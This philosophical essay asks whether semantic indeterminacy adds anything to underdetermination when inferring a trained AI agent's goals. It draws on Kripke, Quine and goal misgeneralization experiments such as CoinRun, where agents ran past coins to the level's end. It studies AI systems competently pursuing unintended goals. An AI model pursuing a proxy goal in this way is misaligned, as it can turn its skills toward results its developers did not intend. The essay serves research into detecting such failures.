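# Does semantic indeterminacy add anything to underdetermination in AI alignment?

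## Unknown goals and unfixed goals

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers of present-day systems do not write those goals into the program as instructions. They train a system on examples or rewards, then infer its goals from its behavior. The inference is unreliable because behavior that fits one goal usually fits several. Most people in the field regard this as a gap in knowledge, in that the system has some goal and its developers may be wrong about which. Some philosophers suspect that there may be no fact about which of several goals a system has, so that even someone who knew every number inside the system and its whole history would have nothing to be right or wrong about. It is far from obvious that this suspicion, even if correct, should worry an engineer who already has to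 live with ordinary uncertainty. Judging whether it should requires distinguishing an unknown goal from an unfixed one, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Training by reward

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is an encoded situation, such as the pixels of a camera image, the screen of a video game, or a stretch of text. The network combines this input with its weights through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output, such as a score for each action the system could take. Changing the weights can change which action the system takes in the same situation.

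In reinforcement learning, developers place a network in a situation, let it act, and use a scoring rule, called the reward function, to assign a number to how well things went. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make well-rewarded actions more probable in similar situations. After many rounds, often millions, the developers stop training and keep the weights. The finished network ordinarily runs without the reward function, and none of its weights is labeled "goal".

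The training distribution is the range of situations a system encounters in training and how often it encounters each. The deployment distribution is the equivalent for situations it encounters in use. The two rarely match. A situation unlike those in training is out-of-distribution, and such situations are the real test of a developer's guess about the system's goal.

A little notation shows why training cannot single out one goal. Let *D* be the training distribution, *s* a situation, *w* the weights, and *a(w, s)* the action that a network with those weights takes in *s*. For tasks that take a single step, training searches for weights that make the average reward as high as possible:

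*J(w)* = the average of *R(s, a(w, s))* over situations *s* drawn from *D*

Another reward function, *R′*, might return the same numbers as *R* in every situation that *D* can produce and different numbers elsewhere. The average reward under *R′* would then equal the average under *R* for every choice of *w*, and the individual rewards during training would also be the same. Given the same starting weights and random draws, a developer who had *R′* in mind would therefore end up with the same final weights as one who had *R* in mind.

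Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in its own offices to return to a charging dock, and a green lamp hangs over every dock in the building and nowhere else. In those offices, a reward for reaching docks and a reward for reaching green lamps reinforce the same behavior. In a hotel where green lamps mark the fire exits, the two goals require different behavior, and the robot will go either to the dock or to an exit. Researchers have run a similar experiment with a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the training levels. Although the data fit both goals, the outcome is not pure chance, because every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit its data over others. That bias may well have pushed the robot toward one goal or the other before it left the offices, but the developers do not know which.

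### Four bodies of fact

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence fits several hypotheses, although one of them may be true. The robot's record in the offices underdetermines its goal in this sense. Semantic indeterminacy occurs when no fact settles what a state or symbol means, even with all the non-semantic facts held fixed. Non-semantic facts are those we can state without words such as "means", "refers to" or "is a goal for". Applied to goals, semantic indeterminacy concerns goal content, which is what a goal is a goal for, such as reaching docks or reaching green lamps.

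*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* considers two accounts that contradict each other but fit exactly the same possible evidence. If some fact makes one true and the other false, the choice between them is merely underdetermined. If there is no such fact, the choice is indeterminate. An investigator is equally stuck in either case, which is no doubt why people confuse the two, but only in the first is there a fact she is missing.

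People who agree that the evidence or the facts "leave the goal open" for a trained network may have very different evidence or facts in mind, so both terms need to be specified. The table separates four bodies of fact, each containing the one before it. The right-hand column gives the counterpart for a person who uses the word "plus", a case discussed below.

| Body of fact | For a trained network | For a person who says "plus" |
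|---|---|---|
| Training behavior | What it did in the situations it met in training | The sums she has worked out so far |
| Total behavior | What it would do in every possible situation | The answer she would give to every possible sum |
| Internals | All of that, with its weights and the computations that run on them | All of that, with the state of her brain and whatever passes through her mind |
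| History and surroundings | All of that, with how training produced it and what it is connected to in the world | All of that, with how she learned the word and how people around her use it |

One of these bodies of facts underdetermines a goal when it leaves open something that a wider body settles. The goal is indeterminate when even the widest body, which adds history and surroundings to everything in the narrower ones, leaves something open.

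The robot example shows how a question about goals can remain open after we consider a wider set of facts, though a still wider set might settle it. The robot's training behavior doesn't settle whether its goal is to reach docks or green lamps. Its total behavior also includes what it would do in the hotel. Suppose it would go to the green lamp over the fire exit, and would do the same in every similar case. This still doesn't show that its goal is to reach lamps, because a goal produces behavior only together with beliefs, or whatever plays the role of beliefs in a robot. A robot that seeks green lamps would take the same routes in every possible building as one that seeks docks but incurably believes that every green lamp marks a dock.

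Inspecting the robot's internals might show whether its goal is docks or lamps. Researchers might find separate states that track docks and lamps, and see which one drives the wheels. Or they might find only one state, active whenever a green lamp is in view. The reward in the offices came from touching the dock and would have come without any lamp, so one could argue from the robot's history that the state stands for docks and that the robot in the hotel is making a mistake. But one could also argue that the state stands for lamps, because it responds only to them. If nothing in the robot's entire history and surroundings favors either reading, its goal content is indeterminate. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies and other small dark moving things raises the same difficulty for animals.

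An appeal to history does not automatically settle the matter either. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) examines teleosemantics, a family of theories on which the content of a creature's inner states depends on what explained its ancestors' evolutionary success. A theory of content gives, for each possible content *P*, a condition that a state must meet to have *P* as its content. Bergman calls a theory semantically indeterminate if some state meets the conditions for two or more contents at once.

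Bergman gives the toy example of a theory on which a thought has as its content any fact that helped to cause it. His thought that his mother is tall was caused partly by her being 180 cm tall and partly by his visiting his parents for Christmas, so on this theory it has both contents. The theory still excludes some contents, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, since that fact presumably played no part in causing the thought. Serious versions of teleosemantics exclude more, but it is still hard to narrow them down to a single content. Bergman proposes that we can accept the remaining indeterminacy as a correct description of the facts, though others see it as a defect in the theory.

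Some indeterminacy of meaning is ordinary. *Ramsification and Semantic Indeterminacy* gives the example of the square-root sign in the calculus of real numbers. Mathematicians standardly define the square root of *x*, when *x* is zero or greater, as the *y* that is zero or greater and for which *y*² = *x*. This definition doesn't cover negative numbers, so neither the way mathematicians use the sign nor any fact about the numbers seems to determine whether "2 is the square root of −4" is true or false in that calculus. An opponent can reply that usage fixes an answer that nobody can know, as some philosophers hold about vague words like "bald", but this is hard to believe when mathematicians chose to leave negative numbers out of the definition.

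### Plus and quus

The square-root sign is open only beyond the edge of its definition. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), developed an argument that threatens to make meaning open everywhere. Take someone who has done many sums in her life, all of them with numbers smaller than 57. (Everyone has some such limit, since a life holds only finitely many sums, and 57 is merely convenient.) Somebody now asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she ought to answer 5, because what she meant by the word in the past was a different function, quus:

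*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

So 20 quus 30 is 50, 56 quus 56 is 112, and 57 quus 1 is 5. Counting from zero, plus and quus agree on 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers and disagree on the infinitely many others. Every sum she has ever done is among the 3,249. For 68 and 57, which are not among those pairs, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5.

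Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it *true* that she meant plus. He need not doubt that 68 and 57 add up to 125. He asks what it is about her that ties her word to that function and not to the other. It is natural to hear this as a question about how anyone could *know* what she meant, which would merely repeat the case of the robot in the offices and suggest setting her some larger sums. But Kripke allows the inquirer unlimited access to the facts about her behavior and her mind, and then asks which of them is the fact that she meant plus. If the inquirer finds none, the reason can't be a lack of information.

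The example is set up so that her past sums don't help. Her total behavior also includes what she would have said if asked, and she would have said 125 yesterday, but Kripke has two objections to relying on such dispositions. First, they are finite and plus is not, because some numbers are so long that she would die before hearing them out. Second, they include her mistakes. Suppose she regularly forgets to carry when adding three-digit numbers, and would answer 903 to 498 plus 515, where the sum is 1,013. If she means whatever function fits her answers, then 903 is the right answer for her, and she has never made a mistake. We can call 903 a mistake only if we have already established that she meant plus, which is what her dispositions were supposed to explain.

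Her thoughts do not obviously settle what she meant either. As a child she may have told herself that adding means counting out two heaps and then counting them together. But she has also used the word "count" only finitely many times. The sceptic can propose that by "count" she meant *quount*, where to quount a combined heap is to count it in the usual way unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more items, in which case the result is 5. A formula pictured in her head is likewise only a string of symbols, and something has to determine how she is to apply it. Philosophers still dispute whether any fact passes Kripke's test, including facts about her teachers and her community.

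A neural network can illustrate the difference between what is unknown and what is unfixed. Suppose engineers train a network on sums of numbers below 57 and then give it 68 and 57. Before running it, they may have no idea whether it will output 125 or 5. Its training behavior underdetermines the answer, but one test settles it. Now suppose the network outputs 125 here but 903 for 498 and 515. The question is then whether it is a faulty adder or a faultless device for computing some other function. Further tests will give a more exact record of its outputs but have no bearing on that question. An engineer may well not care, as long as she has the record. Anyone who thinks she should care needs to explain what the record leaves out.

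### Quine, Chomsky and the physics of foreigners

Philosophers had argued over this point years before Kripke's book appeared. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess. After finding out which words signal agreement and disagreement, the linguist tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on later occasions.

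The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains the difficulty. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a momentary stage in the life of a rabbit. If a linguist had translated "gavagai" as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part", speakers would have agreed and disagreed on exactly the same occasions. She might try pointing first to the ear and then to the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. To ask this, she must already have translated "is the same as". A "yes" appears to favor whole rabbits if that translation is right, but if the native phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", "yes" is also the right answer for rabbit parts.

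Quine concluded from this that neither the evidence nor any fact determines what "gavagai" refers to. In the encyclopedia's terms, his scepticism was constitutive, about whether there is such a fact, rather than epistemological, about whether the linguist could discover it.

*Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, by the linguist Noam Chomsky, criticizes Quine for a narrowly Humean picture of how people acquire language, as a web of sentences associated with one another and with stimuli. Chomsky's more relevant objection here, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that linguists are in the same position as other scientists. Any set of data is compatible with more than one theory, yet nobody infers from this that there is no fact of the matter about tables and trees. If a translation likewise goes beyond the behavior on which the linguist bases it, that is no more reason to deny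 facts about meaning than to deny facts about physics.

Quine (1968), in *To Chomsky*, granted half of this. Translation is like physics in that all possible observations leave incompatible theories standing. But he thought the likeness fails because there is no standpoint above physics from which to judge it. A person can only take the best available theory of nature and reason from within it. Suppose she does so, accepting electrons and curved space-time, and takes as given every truth about nature, known or unknown, observable or unobservable, past or future. The underdetermination of physics is then no longer at issue, since she has adopted a theory. Quine claimed that the choice between rival translations remains open even given "the whole truth about nature", and this is the sense in which indeterminacy is additional to underdetermination.

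The whole truth about nature includes the speakers' brains, their upbringing and everything around them. Quine was therefore making a claim about the widest of the four bodies of fact, the one that includes history and surroundings, while Chomsky's objection applies to a claim about total behavior. This mismatch caused much of the irritation in their exchange. But Chomsky could fairly have answered that Quine had so far only asserted a difference between indeterminacy and underdetermination and had not shown that it exists.

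Quine (1970) tried to show it in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*. He complained that readers had mistaken his "gavagai" example, about a rabbit, for the foundation of the doctrine. "Gavagai" has a good translation as a whole sentence, and the example shows only that the reference of terms within a sentence is open. He preferred an argument from physics. Suppose two physical theories, A and B, contradict each other but agree on every possible observation. A translator who believes A wants to translate the theory of a physicist who speaks an unknown language. She can match his observation sentences to her own by noting what prompts him to accept them. She has to guess at his theoretical sentences, and a guess is ultimately justified by how well the observation sentences that follow from it match his. Since A and B have the same observational consequences, she can translate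 him as believing either one, even though she believes A herself.

More data will not help the translator choose between A and B, because no data support one over the other. Asking the speaker will not help either, because he will answer in the language she is translating, and she can interpret his answers under either reading. Simplicity might help if one reading gave shorter translations, or she might abandon both because they are too convoluted. Quine asks for a case in which A and B require about the same amount of contortion, but in different places. He held that she will then settle on whichever reading she happens to think of first.

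Quine anticipated the suggestion that we look inside the foreign physicist's head to find out what he believes, and warned that the image of a black box is misleading. He wrote that it is reasonable to expect a distinct physical mechanism behind every genuinely distinct mental state, but not behind every distinction that can be phrased in traditional mental vocabulary. He doubted the very significance of asking whether the physicist really believes A rather than B. This is a sound warning but a weak argument, because Quine gives a reason not to count on finding a difference in the brain but no independent reason to think that there is none.

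Quine acknowledged that his argument establishes indeterminacy of translation only to the extent that the reader already accepts that all possible observations underdetermine physics. Someone who thinks those observations leave only the most speculative parts of physics unsettled need accept indeterminacy only in the translation of those parts.

Later writers have mostly argued about whether Quine was entitled to treat translation and physics differently. Dagfinn Føllesdal, in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Under-Determination of the Theory of Nature* (1973), gave a sympathetic answer. On his account, a theory of nature covers everything there is to be right or wrong about. A translation manual only correlates one such theory with another, so there is nothing further for it to be true to. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) appeals to Quine's view of claims about reference. For Quine, to say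 that a neighbor's word "rabbit" refers to rabbits is just to say that pairing his word with one's own belongs to a scheme that accommodates all the observable behavior. If several schemes do that equally well, there is nothing further for one of them to get right. This makes sense of the doctrine, but a reader who thinks of reference as a relation between words and things, which a scheme may capture or miss, will want a reason to give up that view.

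Richard Rorty doubted that the asymmetry between physics and translation could be maintained. If both face rivals that no observation can eliminate, then calling only physics factual requires a notion of being "about the world", and Rorty remarked that the positivists had used this same notion to explain "analytic". Quine had rejected the distinction between analytic truths, which hold by meaning alone, and synthetic ones. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, which quotes Rorty's remark, argues that anyone who accepts the first distinction must accept the second, and leaves open whether to keep both or drop both. This is a problem for Quine, but much less of one for people who never shared his hostility to analytic truth, and they can go on using his distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy.

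Michael Friedman argued in *Physicalism and the Indeterminacy of Translation* (1975) that if indeterminacy means that the physical truths do not determine the correct translation, Quine has to show that they do not. Showing that observable behavior does not determine it is not enough. Facts about meaning could depend on physical facts even if no one could define meaning in the vocabulary of physics.

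A dilemma from Robert Kirk, summarized in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also shows this gap. Quine's argument works if the only facts about translation are how observation sentences match, and those facts fit more than one manual. But these assumptions already imply indeterminacy, so the appeal to physics adds nothing to the argument. A reader who doesn't grant them has no reason to accept the conclusion.

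According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, a decent translation presumably also has to preserve links among sentences, such as the tendency of people who accept one sentence to accept another. In some late works, Quine called it a "conjecture" that two translation manuals could preserve all of those links and still differ over what whole sentences convey, and the entry describes that word as apt.

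The case for indeterminacy of reference is stronger, and Quine thought it had a trivial proof. The proof maps each physical object to a stand-in, such as all of space-time outside it, and reinterprets each predicate so that it is true of a stand-in exactly when the original predicate was true of the original object. The two changes cancel out, so every sentence keeps its overall significance. We can redescribe the robot's goal in the same way, exchanging every object for its stand-in, and nobody would have reason to build or test the robot differently. The proof therefore establishes only a harmless kind of indeterminacy. It doesn't establish an indeterminacy between docks and green lamps, which would matter because a dock and a lamp can be in different places.

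Some objections to Quine lose their force when the subject is a machine. John Searle and others objected that his view has the absurd consequence that speakers do not know what they themselves mean. A person may feel certain that she means rabbits when she says "rabbit", but few would grant the same authority to a network's reports about its own goals, which are further outputs in need of interpretation. However, Quine was less sweeping about minds than his doctrine of translation suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that most attributions of belief are factual, made true by the believer's neurophysiological state, even if nobody can in practice specify that state. He reserved "no fact of the matter" for cases that nothing in the nerves, and hence nothing in actual or potential behavior, would decide.

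A philosopher who claims that a network's goal is indeterminate therefore cannot simply borrow Quine's result. She has to argue that the network's weights, computations, history and surroundings together leave the goal open, and specify which contents it is open between. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* suggests that indeterminacy of translation comes in degrees and that the degree is probably not very high. Bergman similarly observes that indeterminacy of content in general need not mean that every interpretation is acceptable. For example, a robot whose goal is open between docks and green lamps would still not have the goal of flooding the building.

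## What the CoinRun agent learned

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in an environment, handles levels it has never seen. A program generates each level from a number, so new levels are easy to produce. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The agent earns a reward only for reaching the coin. A level ends when the character reaches the coin, hits an obstacle or has used up 1,000 time steps.

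An agent that heads for coins and an agent that heads right will score the same if the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels like this to find out which of the two behaviors it would learn. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, and its network saw only the pixels of the current frame. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels and learned to reach the coin reliably.

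The researchers then tested the agent, without further training, in levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened consistently across several random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and the other random parts of training.

The intended objective in CoinRun was to get the coin. The agent's behavioral objective, the goal it appears to be optimizing judging by what it does, was something like going right. The reward was not at fault, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that gets stuck or runs into a monster has instead lost its competence. Langosco and colleagues consider that failure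 less dangerous, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad results.

They argue that goal misgeneralization has two preconditions. The training levels must vary enough to teach robust skills, and there must be a proxy, meaning a different reward that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it in testing. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, but meeting them doesn't guarantee the failure. Whether it occurs depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training method, which tends to favor proxies that are simpler than the intended objective or that give more frequent feedback.

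### How often the agent got the coin

An agent that heads right will often collect the coin anyway, because the coin lies in its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Their baseline, a program that cycles at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, got it in 55.50%. They suggest that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may be due only to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level they watched, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

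A better comparison uses the same agent twice, once with the coin visible and once with it invisible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports this comparison from a replication that used a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. The agent earned nearly identical rewards in the two conditions, which suggests that it got coins only by bumping into them by chance. Langosco and colleagues had also computed how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, and their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that baseline predicted. Both results indicate that the agent mainly goes right, but together they leave it unclear whether the coin attracts it a little or not at all. "Go right, with a weak preference for coins" is therefore also a possible behavioral objective.

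Small changes to the training levels had a large effect on what the agents learned. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was placed at random. A share of just 2%, which would be 2,000 out of 100,000 levels, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to produce an agent that went for coins anywhere.

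The 2% figure is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that the original CoinRun experiment tested no share between 0 and 2%. They built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior. With standard training, about 1% of such levels was enough in one game, but the other two needed about 10%. The 2% result is also not direct evidence of what the original agent was pursuing when it ran past coins, because changing the training levels produces a different network with different weights.

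### A wall the agent could pass through

In training, the coin lay next to a tall wall at the right end of the level. An agent that seeks such walls would also run past a coin in the middle of the level, so the random-coin test cannot distinguish "move right" from "move to the wall". Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the character can pass through. An agent seeking the wall should stop there, or come back after overshooting. Their agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

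The network's second output gave a different answer. The agent was trained with an actor-critic method. One part of the network, the actor, chooses the actions, and another part, the critic, estimates from the same screen how much reward is still to come. The two share the layers that process the image. During training, the algorithm compares the result of an action with the critic's estimate and makes the action more probable if the result was better. After training, the critic does not affect what the agent does.

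The researchers fed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin on the screen. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been in training. The actor still moved on to positions that the critic rated lower. The researchers say the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

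They also mapped which pixels most influence the critic's estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, although the researchers caution that the coin may still have some effect on the estimate.

The actor thus tracked the direction, while the critic, in the same network, tracked the wall. A person who uses "goal" for whatever drives behavior can reasonably deny that the system has two goals, since the critic chooses no actions in the finished agent. The mismatch is more of a warning about inferring goals from a network's internals. An investigator who had found only the critic's estimates would have had good evidence for "move to the wall", but would have mispredicted the agent's behavior at the permeable wall every time.

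The wall test shows how the agent's habits extend to a situation that the training reward never covered. In training, the level ended as soon as the character reached the coin, so the agent had no chance to learn what to do at the wall. The claim that the test reveals a goal the agent had all along goes beyond that evidence.

### Five candidate goals

Writers on CoinRun do not all name the same goal. Langosco and colleagues speak both of moving right and of navigating to the right-hand end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that the agent learned to "go to the end of the level". Armstrong and colleagues write down a reward that pays 1 when the character first gets to the right of the level and nothing afterwards. In ordinary levels these are interchangeable, but they are different goals, and it is worth checking which of them the experiments have distinguished.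 Take five candidates:

- Coin: reach the coin.
- End: reach the farthest point to the right that the level allows.
- Wall: be next to the end wall.
- Right: keep moving right.
- Right, then coin: move right for the first 1,000 time steps, then go back for the coin.

The last of these, "right, then coin", is modeled on quus, with 1,000 time steps in place of 57, and nobody would propose it seriously. Since a CoinRun level ends after 1,000 steps, "right" and "right, then coin" require the same behavior in every level that anyone has played. The table gives a test that distinguishes each pair.

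| | End | Wall | Right | Right, then coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coin** | Random coin | Random coin | Random coin | Random coin |
| **End** | | Permeable wall | None so far | None so far |
| **Wall** | | | Permeable wall | Permeable wall |
| **Right** | | | | None so far |

The random-coin test counts against "coin" and the permeable wall counts against "wall". That leaves "end", "right" and "right, then coin", which no test has separated, though suitable tests are easy to think of. A level where the only way to the far end first leads some distance to the left would separate "end" from "right", but neither Langosco and colleagues nor the two teams that repeated their experiment report such a level. A level that lasts longer than 1,000 steps would separate "right, then coin" from the other two.

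The original agent does not need to be tested on the longer level, because its network had no memory and saw one frame at a time. The same screen gives the same action probabilities at step 1,001 as at step 10, so the agent cannot change its behavior merely because a certain number of steps has passed. This argument does not apply to the replication by Shah and colleagues, because their network included a memory component that could in principle count steps. For that agent, one would have to run the longer level or inspect the weights.

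All three gaps are cases of underdetermination, since a further test or inspecting the agent's network would close them. But the top row of the table assumes that an agent seeking the coin would recognize it anywhere, which may not hold. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent trained on a fixed coin "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". Such an agent would still seek coins but be mistaken about where they are, much like a delivery robot that mistakes every green lamp for a charging dock. Moving the coin to more places will not show whether the agent seeks the right-hand end of the level or seeks coins and takes the right-hand end to be where they are. The critic's value estimates do not respond to the coin, even at the end of the level. This is some evidence against the second description, but the actor, not the critic, chooses the agent's moves. If the CoinRun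 agent's goal content is indeterminate at all, the indeterminacy is more likely to be between these two descriptions than in the three gaps in the table.

### Mazes, keys and chests

The other experiments by Langosco and colleagues used mazes. In the first, a mouse learned to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. When the cheese lay elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Agents trained with a larger region were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though it no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was.

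In the second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that was in a different place each time, so it could not rely on position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to match either the color or the shape of its original target. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n=102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem).

The agent's goal may not have been simply to reach yellow things. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They first found that the original software shrank the screen before passing it to the network, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they corrected this flaw, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red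 line, but many chose a green line over the yellow gem.

The explanation lies in how computers store images. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high number in both the red and the green grid. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either grid. An agent that relies on the red grid will hardly respond to a green line, while one that relies on the green grid will respond to it as readily as to anything yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that which grid an agent comes to rely on is arbitrary and can change with the random seed alone. They found that an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for about 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, so something besides the choice of grid also affected its behavior. However, *Understanding Goal Generalisation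 in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which covers more than 100 training pipelines, found that shape tended to influence behavior more strongly than color in agents trained on a single goal object.

"Yellow" was thus the observers' own category. "Bright in the green grid" describes what some of the agents learned better, and a green object would fit that description without being yellow. The list of candidate goals for CoinRun may be incomplete in the same way, because all but the artificial one are goals a human player would think of.

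In the third game, the agent collected keys, each of which could open one chest, and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in testing twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed its own inventory. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioral objective as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". This vague description is probably accurate. Shah and colleagues found a similarly mixed result in a game with apples, shields and monsters. An agent trained only on short games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters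 had gone. It collected more of them than an agent trained on long games, but fewer than one that always preferred shields would have. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum.

### Defining the failure

To say that an agent misgeneralizes its goal, one must be able to say that it is pursuing a goal at all. The formal definition by Langosco and colleagues does this by comparing two kinds of explanation for a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in one run. The first kind treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward *R*. The second treats it as a device, which follows a fixed rule for responding to what it observes. Each reward starts with a prior probability η(*R*), and *p*(τ | *R*) is the probability that an agent pursuing *R* would produce τ. The overall probability of the trajectory, if an agent produced it, is

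*p*agent(τ) = the sum, over all rewards *R*, of *p*(τ | *R*) × η(*R*)

and *p*device(τ) is the same kind of sum over devices. A policy, which is a system's rule for choosing actions, undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and *p*agent(τ) is on average greater than *p*device(τ) there. The definition does not then name the goal. It gives a probability for every candidate, proportional to *p*(τ | *R*) × η(*R*).

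What this does to the CoinRun candidates is easiest to see by comparing two rewards at a time:

probability of *R*₁ given τ / probability of *R*₂ given τ = [*p*(τ | *R*₁) / *p*(τ | *R*₂)] × [η(*R*₁) / η(*R*₂)]

Suppose that "coin" and "right" start out equally probable. In a training level both predict the same run, so the first fraction on the right-hand side is 1 and the odds stay even. Then the agent runs past a coin in a test level. If a coin-seeker would do that 1% of the time and a right-mover 90% of the time, the odds become 90 to 1 in favor of "right". But "right" and "right, then coin" predict the same run in every level that ends by step 1,000, so however many of these levels the agent plays, the odds between the two remain what the investigator assumed at the start.

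The resulting distribution measures an investigator's uncertainty about which of the listed rewards underlies the behavior. The calculation assumes that one of them does, so it describes underdetermination. If no fact settled which goal the agent had, the formula would still return ordinary-looking probabilities.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They generated paths by rule, such as the shortest path to the target's former location, rather than with trained networks. The candidate goals were every accessible square and the moving target. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the misgeneralizing paths, and 0.0674 for paths made by random wandering that continued until it hit a memorized route. They did not do the calculation for the CoinRun agent, and they concede that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that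 a useful prior over goals is hard to define.

Much also depends on how one defines *p*(τ | *R*). One option they mention is to train an agent on *R* and record what it does. If that training used the original CoinRun levels, "coin" and "end" would produce the same agent, and the definition could not distinguish them even after the random-coin test.

The definition also does not specify what counts as "low reward". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls it semi-formal for this reason, and notes that Shah and colleagues set no reference value either. This matters in CoinRun, where an agent that ignores the coin can still collect it in more than half of the levels.

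Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the shortfall from the best achievable reward. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call a level distinguishing if a policy that is ideal for the proxy can fall short of the best result for the true goal by more than *C*. Let α be the share of such levels in training and β the larger share in use. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the other training levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss in training is at most α. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α is no greater than ε, it may accept this one. In use, the same policy can fall short by more than β × *C*. They prove only that this can happen, and deliberately leave out inductive bias, which determines whether it does.

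Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without relying on reinforcement learning or a prior over goals. A system is capable of a task in a given setting if a little further tuning would make it do the task well there. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if one can view the behavior, without any further tuning, as doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the system is capable of the intended task, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

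Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization adds a requirement of capability to Langosco and colleagues' earlier one. Suppose an agent runs skillfully past a coin on a ledge that it could not learn to reach without extensive retraining. The earlier definition would count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. The ordinary CoinRun agent's behavior probably counts as goal misgeneralization under both definitions. Armstrong and colleagues applied a proprietary algorithm to an agent trained in the usual way. The algorithm used images of unrewarded test levels to derive two candidate rewards, one for going right and one for getting the coin, and a human picked the second. After another 100,000 time steps, a two-thousandth of the original training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

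Shah and colleagues' definition also differs from the earlier one in allowing a system to have several goals at once. Their example is a toy assistant that books flights by giving a weight to cost, to stops and to night travel. It wrongly learns the weights 1, −5 and 2, but its choices are equally consistent with 0.999, −5 and 2. They note this in a footnote and call such alternatives irrelevant for their purposes. In the earlier definition, the candidate goals for CoinRun share a fixed total probability, so one can become more probable only if another becomes less so. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the agent's behavior in the random-coin levels is consistent with "end", "wall" and "right" all at once, and the permeable wall rules out "wall" only in levels that have one. The definition does not require the system to represent any of these goals internally or to have a "desire" to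 pursue it.

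## The case that only behavior matters

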